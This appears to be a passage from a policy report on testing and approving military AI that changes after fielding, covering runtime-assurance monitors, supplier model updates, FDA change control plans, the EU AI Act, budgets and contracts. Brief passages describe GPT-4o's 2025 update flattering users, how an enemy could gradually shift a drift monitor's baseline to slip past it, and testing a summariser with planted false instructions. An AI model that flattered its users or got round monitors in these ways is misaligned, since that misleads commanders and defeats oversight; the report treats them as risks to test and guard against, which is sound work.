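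### Runtime assurance, step by step

A programme can add runtime assurance, a separately verified monitor that hands control to a simpler, safer function when the learned component goes outside set limits. Unlike the release test, it operates while the system is in use and doesn't require anyone to know which version is running.

In the arrangement that the Department of Defense describes in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the steps are:

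1. The learned model receives an input and proposes an output.
2. A less capable but more dependable fallback stands ready with an alternative.
3. The monitor checks whether the situation or the input was rare in training, whether the proposed output is outside the usual range, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter it.
4. If the checks raise no concern, the system uses the model's output. Otherwise it uses the fallback's.
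5. When the model is dependable again, the monitor can return control to it.

For a detector that learns every night, the fallback could be the locked version from the last release. The programme could also rely on guards or radar.

A system that switches to a fallback when a monitor detects trouble still needs testing. Testers have to verify that the monitor recognises trouble in time, that the system switches promptly in both directions, and that the fallback works adequately. They also have to look for faults that arise only when these parts interact, such as rapid switching back and forth. If the fallback is a person, they have to test whether that person is alert enough to take over.

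### What the monitor can measure

A monitor works best when it can directly measure the quantity that indicates danger, such as an aircraft's height, which instruments can measure many times a second. No instrument at an air base can measure the detector's recall this way. The detector's monitor can check for unusual images or for disagreement with the locked version, but it can't confirm that the sky is empty.

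Learning in operation also makes monitoring harder. If the monitor flags unusual inputs by comparing them with the model's training data, and that data grows every night, the standard for "usual" changes along with the model. An enemy who introduced dark drones gradually could make both the detector and its monitor treat them as normal. The monitor should therefore compare inputs with a fixed dataset that only a formal release can change.

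The monitor also has to switch to the fallback early enough for it to work. In an invented example, an aircraft must stay above 1,000 metres and is descending at 100 metres a second. The fallback can slow the descent by 20 metres a second every second, so it needs 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 metres to stop the descent. If the switch takes half a second, the aircraft descends another 50 metres, so the monitor must act by 1,300 metres. With a fallback half as strong, it would have to act by 1,550 metres. Because the right moment to switch depends on the fallback as well as the danger, a programme that changes either the fallback or the switching point has to recheck the other.

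Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that does this calculation continuously in flight. From the aircraft's current state, it predicts the path that the fallback would fly and finds the smallest safety margin along it, *m*. If *m* is positive, the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. The system then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

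*u* = (1 − *λ*) *u*(pilot) + *λ* *u*(fallback), where *λ* = exp(−*β* max(0, *m*))

The constant *β* sets how gradually the fallback takes over. With *β* = 1, the fallback contributes 5% of the command at a margin of 3, half of it at 0.7, and all of it at zero. The pilot avoids a sudden jolt and keeps some authority until the aircraft reaches the limit.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tested the system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force (the load that a manoeuvre puts on the aircraft and crew). Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points, although the load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond.

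The formal guarantee assumes that the aircraft behaves like a simplified model that treats it as a single point and ignores wind. The pilot was human, so the flights provide no direct evidence about an AI agent's mistakes. Even if the tests were independent, 14 successes out of 14 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

The fallback in these tests was a level 180-degree turn, which is a sensible way to avoid a boundary but could turn the aircraft towards another aircraft in crowded airspace. A locked version kept in reserve as the detector's fallback would also become outdated, so the TEMP should give it its own tests and expiry date.

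### The X-62A flights

The same F-16, known as the X-62A, had already carried machine-learning agents in the Air Combat Evolution programme. In that programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used dogfighting to study how far pilots could trust AI. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, almost 5,000 per flight. The changes continued up to the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and a piloted one. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

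The supplier, Shield AI, said in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that the team changed over 30,000 lines of code and up to eight million parameters per agent in one four-week period. Shield AI trains its agents by reinforcement learning in simulated fights, a method that manual 5000.101 does not cover.

Engineers updated the agents between flights. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a team from a sister programme that shared the aircraft in December 2022 could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours. Aerospace America reports that engineers often changed the software overnight and uploaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or airborne, and that DARPA swapped versions of the agents throughout the flights. Because these accounts describe people preparing and installing each new version, the flights are evidence of fast retraining rather than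 of agents learning as they flew.

The team could work this fast because a separate safety system, developed in the 1990s, monitored more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approached one, the system disengaged the experimental software, stabilised the aircraft and gave control to a safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it added AI. Its chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current that every test flight was therefore "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

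In the earlier notation, the evidence for the safety system remained valid when *f* changed. The safety pilots could also switch off the AI, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. His statement doesn't cover the other flights or how often the automatic system intervened.

The safety system protected the aircraft and the crew but not the mission. An agent that flew smoothly and lost every fight would never have triggered it, so each new agent still needed its own test of skill. The Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the agents won. Such a system would give an air base even less protection, because a detector does the most damage when it fails to act.

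Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* describes a later campaign in which an AI agent used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. At the same time, the Air Force tested constraints meant to keep AI within limits that the operator sets.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the air bases also start using a commercial language model, which turns the detector's alarms and the guards' radio reports into an hourly summary for the base commander. The supplier runs the model on its own computers, so if it replaces the model but keeps the old name, the testers have no parameter file whose fingerprint they can check. Even if the parameters stay the same, a change to the supplier's hidden instructions, safety filters or default settings can alter the summaries.

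Commanders already use such models for far more dangerous work. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through another company's software, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) drew wide attention to silent changes to models. They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of the same 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people concluded that the model had become much worse.

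But Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. In their analysis, the March version mostly answered "prime" and the June version mostly answered "not prime", whatever the number, so the test had measured a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of skill. Chen and colleagues later added 500 numbers that were not prime and still found a drop, from 84% to 51%, but a model that always answered "not prime" would score 50% on the combined set.

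The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code. The code might have been just as good, but any software that ran it automatically would have failed. The commander's summaries could break in the same way if a new version wrote "two drones" where the display needed the digit 2.

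More recently, a supplier's own tests failed to catch a bad update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. In those three days, an assistant that had begun to agree with a commander's every guess about an attack could have badly misled the commander.

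### The 30-day aim

In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". It also made deployment within that time a primary criterion for buying future models.

The wording requires the Department to be able to deploy a model within 30 days. It doesn't explicitly oblige every programme to install it. But the Department also lists testing and certification among the areas where it wants to remove "blockers", and the Barrier Removal Board can waive some test rules. A programme manager who keeps an old model for three months will probably have to explain why.

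The Department argues that military AI is a race and that its staff can't work with models that are "months or years old". Newer models are often more capable and more robust, so a slow test leaves soldiers with a worse tool while an enemy may have a better one. The Department accepts some danger in exchange for speed, stating that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The White House has since taken a similar position. It wants the most advanced models from several suppliers put into use quickly, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a presidential memorandum signed in June.

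According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon had long needed to clear away barriers, but it lacks the means to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so users may trust them too much at first. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, users find out on the job and may then stop using it. War on the Rocks also says that the Pentagon relies on test results from the companies that sell the models.

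The disagreement depends partly on how often updates are bad and how long testing takes. Suppose the bases' language model makes 50 errors in 1,000 summaries a month. A good update would reduce this to 30, and a bad one would raise it to 250. If *p* is the chance that an update is bad, and a test that takes *d* months would stop a bad version that otherwise stayed in use for a month, the test prevents more errors than the delay causes when

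200*p* > 20*d*(1 − *p*)

A month of testing is worth it only if more than 9% of updates are bad, while a two-day test is worth it if more than about 0.7% are. The error figures are invented. On these figures, the need for speed is a good argument against long tests but a poor one against short ones. The case for a longer test is stronger if a single error could lead to an attack on the wrong target.

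### A harness for continuous evaluation

To keep tests short, testers need their software ready before the model arrives. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, a common system for testing any supplier's model. The unit wanted it to assess new models "as they are released", Peck reported in Military Times.

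The harness should compare how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together do a task. It should also simulate poor communications and automatically try prompts an attacker might use. For the base commander's summaries, this would mean cutting off some of the guards' reports halfway through and planting a false instruction in others.

A common harness would save each programme from building its own, but programmes would still have to write the mission tests, because scores vary too much between tasks for a general test to be enough. War on the Rocks cites a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but those rates don't indicate how often a model would report a drone that wasn't there.

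The prime-number episode suggests how to write such tests. The test set should include hours with no drones as well as hours with several; otherwise, a model that always reports a drone could score well. Testers should record a summary's accuracy separately from its format, so they can tell a lost skill from a formatting change that a small software fix would solve. They also need enough runs, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it invents a drone in 2% of summaries, testers need 149 summaries for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

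A supplier that hosts its own model can see all the test questions sent to it and could train the next version on them, even by accident. That would compromise the sealed test set, so the programme should run the most important tests on government-controlled computers.

### What a plan can require of the supplier

The TEMP for the base commander's summaries could include four requirements, which the programme would then have to write into the supplier's contract.

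| Requirement | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The bases use one dated version until the programme approves another | The supplier will eventually stop supporting it |
| Notice of change | 30 days' notice of any change that could alter the answers, including changes to instructions, filters and settings | Urgent security repairs can't wait 30 days |
| Mission test suite | Testers run the same 600 cases on every version, plus 100 new ones | Familiar cases wear out |
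| Right to refuse | The old version stays available for 90 days after a refusal | The programme still has to find a replacement |

*All entries are invented.*

A supplier may not realise that a small change matters to the bases, so the programme shouldn't rely on notice alone. It can also check for changes by sending the same 50 harmless prompts every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. Some variation is normal, but if the summaries suddenly became twice as long, testers would have reason to call the supplier. For urgent security repairs, the plan could allow the change at once and require the mission tests within two days.

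The programme has strong support for a right to refuse changes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that agency personnel depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's main principles to become requirements in government contracts.

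But the White House did not define a material change, and "Federal Government" could mean a contracting official who has never seen the test results. The TEMP should therefore treat any change that could alter the answers as material, and require the test agency's report before anyone approves it. Common test methods for national security AI may help later. The White House gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit them, including ways to verify and sustain high-security systems.

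The public text of the memorandum does not contain the one-month deadline for deploying new models that War on the Rocks attributes to it. A programme can therefore use the memorandum to insist on approving a change without breaking any timetable in it. The programme can also refuse a new version and still meet the 30-day aim in the January strategy if the supplier offers that version on time and the bases keep the old one until the new one passes.

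A right to refuse is of little use if refusing would leave the base commander with no summaries. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon increased the number of suppliers approved for its most secret networks from one to eight in May 2026. This makes it easier to keep a second model in reserve. The programme would have to run the mission tests on the reserve model too, and rerun them whenever the supplier changed it.

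## Approving changes in advance

A right to refuse a new version is useful only if somebody can decide quickly whether to accept it. For the drone detector, the TEMP therefore needs a standing procedure for change, which the Department of Defense's manuals seem to allow but don't describe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before companies may sell them, has worked out the same idea in much more detail as the predetermined change control plan.

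The FDA started from a similar position to the Pentagon's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a significant change normally requires a new application. The FDA proposed change control plans for machine learning in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now make a significant change without a new application if the change follows a plan the agency has already authorised.

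The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) gives the details. The guidance is not binding, but the law it is based on is.

### The three parts of an FDA plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Retraining on new data of the same type is usually suitable, and so is adding support for a new make of scanner that produces the same kind of image. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether all hospitals will get the same version. No change may take the device outside its intended use.

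The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and keep the test data separate, retrain the model, measure its performance, and install each update and inform users. The manufacturer fixes the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original and the last modified version, which helps stop small losses from adding up over many releases. A version that fails stays out of use, and the manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

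The third part is the impact assessment. The manufacturer compares the unmodified device with the device after each separate change, describes the benefits and risks, and explains how the tests in the protocol will control those risks. It then assesses how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, the drone detector's developer might add snowy images to the training set and separately compress the model to make it faster. Each change alone might lower recall by one point, which is tolerable, but together they might lower it by four because the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn the extra kind of scene.

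The FDA also suggests a table linking every change to its methods in the protocol. A reviewer can use it to find changes that have no test, much as a decision-maker can use the decision support key to find decisions that have no evidence.

### When a change falls outside the plan

The FDA illustrates the limits with hypothetical devices, including software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity (recall) stays within a set margin of the original's. In one scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

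A second device analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its manufacturer can extend it to new smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but adding a thermal camera would require a new application.

In a third example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients. This change is on the list, but the manufacturer has to use a different method from the one planned to establish the right answers, so it also needs a new application. If the drone programme adopted the same rule, retraining on images from the usual cameras would no longer qualify for advance approval once the developer replaced two labellers with one.

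If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to seize it or obtain an injunction. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too, so a manufacturer can't simply lower the pass mark after a version has failed.

### A change plan for the drone detector

A short plan for the detector could fit on one page of the TEMP.

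| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change 1 | Monthly retraining on newer images from the same model of camera at existing bases |
| Permitted change 2 | Adding images from a new base that uses the same model of camera |
| Not permitted | A new sensor, such as a thermal camera; a new target class, such as armed drones; a new alarm threshold; learning in operation |
| Data | Two people label each image; the trusted agent assigns each flight to training or testing before anyone runs a model on it |
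| Retraining | Same code, network design and penalty for a missed drone; a new random seed is allowed |
| Tests for both changes | Overall recall of at least 0.90; by day and by night, recall no more than 2 points below the original version's or the best version's; session with guards |
| Extra tests for change 2 | Independent test images from the new base; target flights there |
| Release | One base for a week, then all of them; guards learn the new weak spots first |
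| Failure | The old version stays in service; no repeat test unless the test equipment was at fault |
| Impact assessment | Newer images may weaken recall on rare drones; images from a snowy base may cause false alarms in the desert, so testers recheck existing bases after change 2 |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or as soon as the threat assessment changes |

*A possible plan for the hypothetical detector; all entries are invented.*

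The list of forbidden changes prevents arguments later. A thermal camera might well improve recall at night, but results from ordinary images would be little evidence of how well it performs. Adding a target class would create a new task and could cause negative flips on the old classes, meaning errors on examples the previous model got right.

By signing this plan, the approver accepts a rate of mistakes instead of a particular model. Suppose three of the year's twelve versions are more than 2 points worse than the original, and the test passes such a version 5% of the time. The programme can then expect 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 bad releases a year, or one about every seven years. If the developer could have each failed version retested twice on fresh images, the chance that a bad version eventually passed would be

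1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

The programme would then get a bad release about every two years and four months. The restriction on repeat tests is therefore as important as the pass mark, although it looks like a minor administrative rule. (These figures are invented.)

### How many devices have such plans?

Few manufacturers have adopted the plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90% of the plans' public records included a list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers to adoption remained unidentified.

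Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), including 15 in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found only 34 in radiology up to April 2026, of which 22 date from 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 reported for 2024, so the two counts can't both be right if they measured the same thing. The radiology review found that the FDA's database and its summaries of individual devices conflicted for 9 of the 34, which may explain part of the difference. All three studies found that most AI devices have no plan.

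The radiology review gave the public documentation for these plans an average score of 5 on an 8-point scale. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may well contain both, but outsiders who want to copy them can't learn from them how to set a threshold.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how a plan was used to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to show that the new version was not inferior to the old one for subgroups of patients. These requirements closely resemble the detector's release test, but the paper covers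 only one update to one product, so it is no evidence that a plan would work for twelve updates a year.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar principle to a much wider range of systems. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

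Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* text, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new assessment, even if its current user keeps it. But changes to a system that continues to learn after entering service don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance and so require a new assessment.

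The drone detector is locked between releases, so it doesn't learn in this sense. But the Act's general definition of a substantial modification, in Article 3(23), also excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment. A company that retrained a locked model every month could therefore argue that its planned retraining needs no new assessment either.

The Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. The FDA's plan is the most developed model available. A provider might write "periodic retraining on new data" and claim that it had determined the change in advance, but a strict assessor would also want the data sources, pass marks and limits.

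Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The provider must have a monitoring plan, collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and use the data to check that the system still complies. Some of the data can come from users. The detector's monitoring plan has the same purpose, but in the Pentagon the programme is responsible for monitoring and must obtain the developer's help through a contract.

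None of this applies to a purely military system, because Article 2(3) excludes AI that is placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the developer also sold the detector to civilian airports, the exclusion would not cover that version, and the rules for it would depend on how the airports used it.

There is also little experience to copy yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

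The EU may also adopt the American plan more directly, as a proposed reform of its medical device rules would introduce predetermined change control plans by name. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a static model, but that a plan helps only with changes they can foresee when they apply.

### European aviation and UK defence

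The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been more cautious about models that change. Its concept paper for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems work in a team with them. The agency's first formal proposal, published in 2025, covers the same two levels and only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

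EASA (2026) then proposed a third issue of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's manual 5000.101 excludes, and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Neither addition permits a system to learn in flight. A developer can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze the model before approval. In a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, EASA called its approach "life-cycle oriented", which is compatible with frozen models as long as someone keeps checking them.

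A detector that learned every night would therefore have no clear route to approval under EASA's guidance. The monthly version fits the guidance better because each release is frozen, but each is also a design change. European aviation rules sort design changes into minor and major, and a company with the right approval may approve its own minor changes. The detector's four classes of change serve a similar purpose.

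The UK Ministry of Defence is the closest comparison to the Pentagon, because it also buys the systems whose use it has to approve. In November 2024 it published the first part of Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive that its own staff must follow. The directive covers AI throughout its life, so a team must continue to show that a system is dependable after it enters service. The main defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee this work. A named senior person would therefore have to answer for the detector's twelfth version as well as its first, but the team would still have to write its own rules for the versions in between.

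| Regime | What the approver approves | Which changes need fresh approval | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | The TEMP, and later the decision to field the system | Those that meet triggers set by the programme manager | The programme, with support from test organisations |
| FDA | The device and its change plan together | Significant changes that are outside the plan or don't follow its protocol | The manufacturer, with the FDA able to intervene |
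| EU AI Act | A high-risk system's conformity, which the provider often assesses itself | Substantial modifications, but not changes fixed at the first assessment | The provider, supervised by national authorities |
| European aviation | A frozen model as part of an aviation product | Major design changes | The company that holds the approval, with the operator |
| UK defence | The system and its risks, within the ministry | Depends on the risks of the particular system | The team responsible for the system |

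### How far the medical analogy holds

The FDA's plan assumes that someone will notice if a permitted change does harm. Hospitals, which can confirm most diagnoses later, can notice much sooner than air bases. If a hospital reads 400 scans a week and 5% of them show the disease, it collects 82 confirmed cases in just over four weeks, against more than a year and a half for an air base that sees one drone a week. (These figures are invented.)

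Even in medicine, the data don't automatically lead to good monitoring. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, argues that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture a gradual decline, because it isn't an event that anyone has to report. It also notes that manufacturers generally keep their models locked after authorisation. The FDA's approach therefore has a short record on the problem the drone programme faces. The programme would need scheduled target flights before it relied on a change plan.

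The second difference is that an enemy can study the detector and adapt to evade it, whereas diseases and patients change over time but not to evade medical software. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise a plan's modifications, tests and performance requirements, which is sensible for doctors and patients. An air base that published the same summary would tell attackers how far the detector's performance could fall before anyone had to act. Like the monitoring thresholds, these limits should stay secret, but the guards' commanders need them to decide how far to trust the detector.

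An enemy can also make an approved plan obsolete. The impact assessment depends on judging which mistakes are likely and how much they matter, and that judgement is wrong once drones carry larger explosives or fly in groups of 50. The FDA's guidance doesn't call for a plan to expire after a fixed time, but the detector's plan expires after a year, or earlier if the threat assessment changes, so that somebody has to review the old reasoning.

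More seriously, the plan excludes the update that a base might need most urgently. If an enemy starts to use a kind of drone that the detector ignores, adding it as a new target class requires a revised TEMP, which could take weeks. The TEMP could provide an emergency route in which the base runs the old and new models together and sounds an alarm if either finds a drone. In the earlier notation, if both keep their usual alarm thresholds,

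*R*(*f*(old) or *f*(new), *P*) ≥ *R*(*f*(old), *P*)

The combined system finds every drone that the old model would have found, so the new model can't reduce recall, but it can add false alarms. If the old model raises 18 false alarms a week and the new one 30, the guards get at most 48. They may tolerate that for two weeks during an attack, while the testers complete the normal process. The programme would have to check in advance that the cameras' processors can run both models without delaying the alarms.

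The third difference is who gives approval. The FDA doesn't sell or use the devices it reviews. In defence, the armed service that wants the detector also pays for it. For an unlisted programme, the official who approves the TEMP also decides whether the programme may proceed, and so has reasons to interpret "same sensor" generously when a release is late. The operational test office is a better counterpart to the FDA, but it is part of the Department and covers only listed programmes.

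Under a medical change plan, the manufacturer tests its own updates and keeps the records, and the FDA doesn't review each version before release. The Pentagon has an advantage here because a TEMP can require government testers to score every version on the independent test dataset. The programme should keep this requirement when it borrows the plan. Otherwise, it would give up its strongest safeguard to copy a system that relies on the threat of legal action against the manufacturer.

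The drone programme has no equivalent threat, since the government is unlikely to seize its own cameras, but it can get some of the same effect through software. The test agency could digitally sign the parameter file of each version that passes under the plan, and the cameras could load only signed files. A commander who wanted an unapproved version would then have to ask the agency for an exception, which would leave a record of who agreed to it.

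## Who carries out the plan after fielding

The test agency can sign off on each month's version of the drone detector only if it still has the staff, test images and developer's files to check it. A whole programme supports the first version, with a budget and a decision date. By the thirtieth version, the people who wrote the TEMP have probably changed jobs, and the programme manager may be busy with a newer system.

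### An owner for every version

One official should own the plan, with the power to order a test, hold back a release and ask for money before it runs out. The programme manager is the obvious choice, because the Department of Defense already makes the manager responsible for the sustainment plan. But managers leave, and one whose system is doing badly has a reason to let the test flights fall behind schedule. The TEMP should therefore assign the job to a post rather than a named person, require a signed handover, and let the test agency hold back a release without the manager's consent.

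The owner also needs staff who understand models well enough to question a good score, and the Department may struggle to supply them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the Department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills. It recommended putting someone in charge of identifying them, with a timeline, but that recommendation was still open almost three years later, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

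ExecutiveGov reports that federal agencies buying AI have also told GAO they lack data scientists who can judge a supplier's proposal or assess how a system performs. GAO found that the agencies in that review, including the Department, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. A programme buying a drone detector may therefore repeat the mistakes of an earlier programme that bought one.

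### The yearly bill

Part three of the TEMP, which covers the budget, has to fund this work in every year of service. The detector's bill for one year might look like this:

| Item | Amount | Cost | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights for release tests | 120 | $240,000 | Guards discover each version's weak spots in service |
| Scheduled target flights | 164 | $328,000 | A fall in recall can go unnoticed for months |
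| New drone images for the extension | 2,400 | $240,000 | Testers score new models on old conditions |
| New core test set | 6,670 images | $667,000 | The old core stays in use past its limit |
| Two analysts and a test engineer | 3 people | $600,000 | Nobody investigates the alerts |
| Computing, stored versions and old processors | – | $150,000 | Testers can't rerun the original version for comparison |
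| Total | | $2,225,000 | |

*All figures are invented.*

If the Air Force cut this budget by 30%, going without the new core for a year would save almost exactly that much. Under the counting argument for reused test sets, using the same 6,670 images for 24 pass-or-fail decisions would widen the guaranteed margin only from 3 points to about 3.9. Cancelling the scheduled target flights would save half as much and remove the only source of recall measurements within weeks. A manager in a hurry might still cancel the flights first, because they tie up a base and no monthly release depends on them. The TEMP should therefore rank the items before anyone has to cut them.

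GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that, according to Air Force and Navy officials, testers rely on programmes to pay for digital tools and other test infrastructure. The detector's testers would then have to ask for money from the manager whose system they were judging. Shared facilities may not solve this problem, because the Department's central fund for large test projects covers only those that meet the needs of more than one service. GAO has also recommended that the Navy make a coherent plan for investing in digital infrastructure for testing ships, and lists that recommendation as open.

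### What the contract has to secure

The Department's manuals bind its own staff, but a developer has to do only what the law and its contract require. Staff cannot carry out several duties in manual 5000.101 without the developer's files, so the programme has to secure rights to those files in the contract.

| Right in the contract | Provision in the manual that depends on it | What testers can't do without it |
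|---|---|---|
| Training and validation data, with labels | Testers have access to both sets | Check whether test flights leaked into training, or whether "routine" new images came from a different camera |
| A copy of every version's parameters | Testers track model versions; bases can return to an earlier one | Run the model on sealed images without showing them to the developer |
| Training code, settings and random seeds | Test plans state when, how and how often the developer trains the model | Confirm that only the data changed, or repeat the training to see how much was luck |
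| Records of how the developer chose and prepared data | The TEMP contains data cards and model cards | Learn which images the developer threw out |
| Confidence scores and logs from the cameras | Test organisations enable timely detection of drift | Compare this week's scores with earlier ones, or trace a missed drone to a particular version |

*The rights are what the manual's provisions imply for the hypothetical detector.*

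The wording of each right determines what testers and the Air Force can do with the parameters. Testers who may look at them only in the developer's office have to take the sealed images there. If testers hold a copy but may use it only for testing, the Air Force can't hire a second company to retrain the model if the first goes bankrupt or triples its price.

Air Force developmental testers told GAO that they rely on acquisition officials to obtain models and data through the contract, which in some cases took an extra year of negotiation. The detector's developer would release twelve versions in that time, and the testers would not have seen the training images for any of them. Army testers also said they often join too late to get their data needs into the contract. GAO also found that the acquisition strategy for the T-7A, an Air Force training jet, did not describe timely access to the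 contractor's test data or digital model.

A programme should therefore ask for these rights while companies are still competing. Once one company has won, the government has much less to bargain with.

Companies can fairly object to handing over everything, since a training method may be the most valuable thing a small firm owns. Demanding it all could also raise the price or drive good bidders away. One compromise is for an outside custodian to hold the training code and release it only if the company fails or stops supporting the model. That works for the code, but testers need the parameters and training data from the first month.

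### Ten projects in GAO's survey

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Department carries out its policy on responsible AI. The policy consists of the ethical principles and six broader tenets, on matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one selected project each. The projects included tools to recognise targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions.

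Most of the ten officials reported taking at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to an NPR story carried by KJZZ. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

The Department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026. If GAO had drawn its ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of 7% to 65%, or about 25 to 246 projects. But GAO did not select the projects at random, so even that range may be wrong. A "don't know" answer is also ambiguous, because another office might have a monitoring plan that the official had never seen.

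Ten answers can still disprove a general claim. If the Department said that every AI project had settled who would monitor it, three officials on such projects who couldn't confirm this would be enough to cast doubt on the claim. For the drone detector, an official who didn't know who would monitor it would be unlikely to ask for next year's monitoring money.

A programme with such gaps could turn to the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office, but the division is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. Of the 64 efforts in the Department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026.

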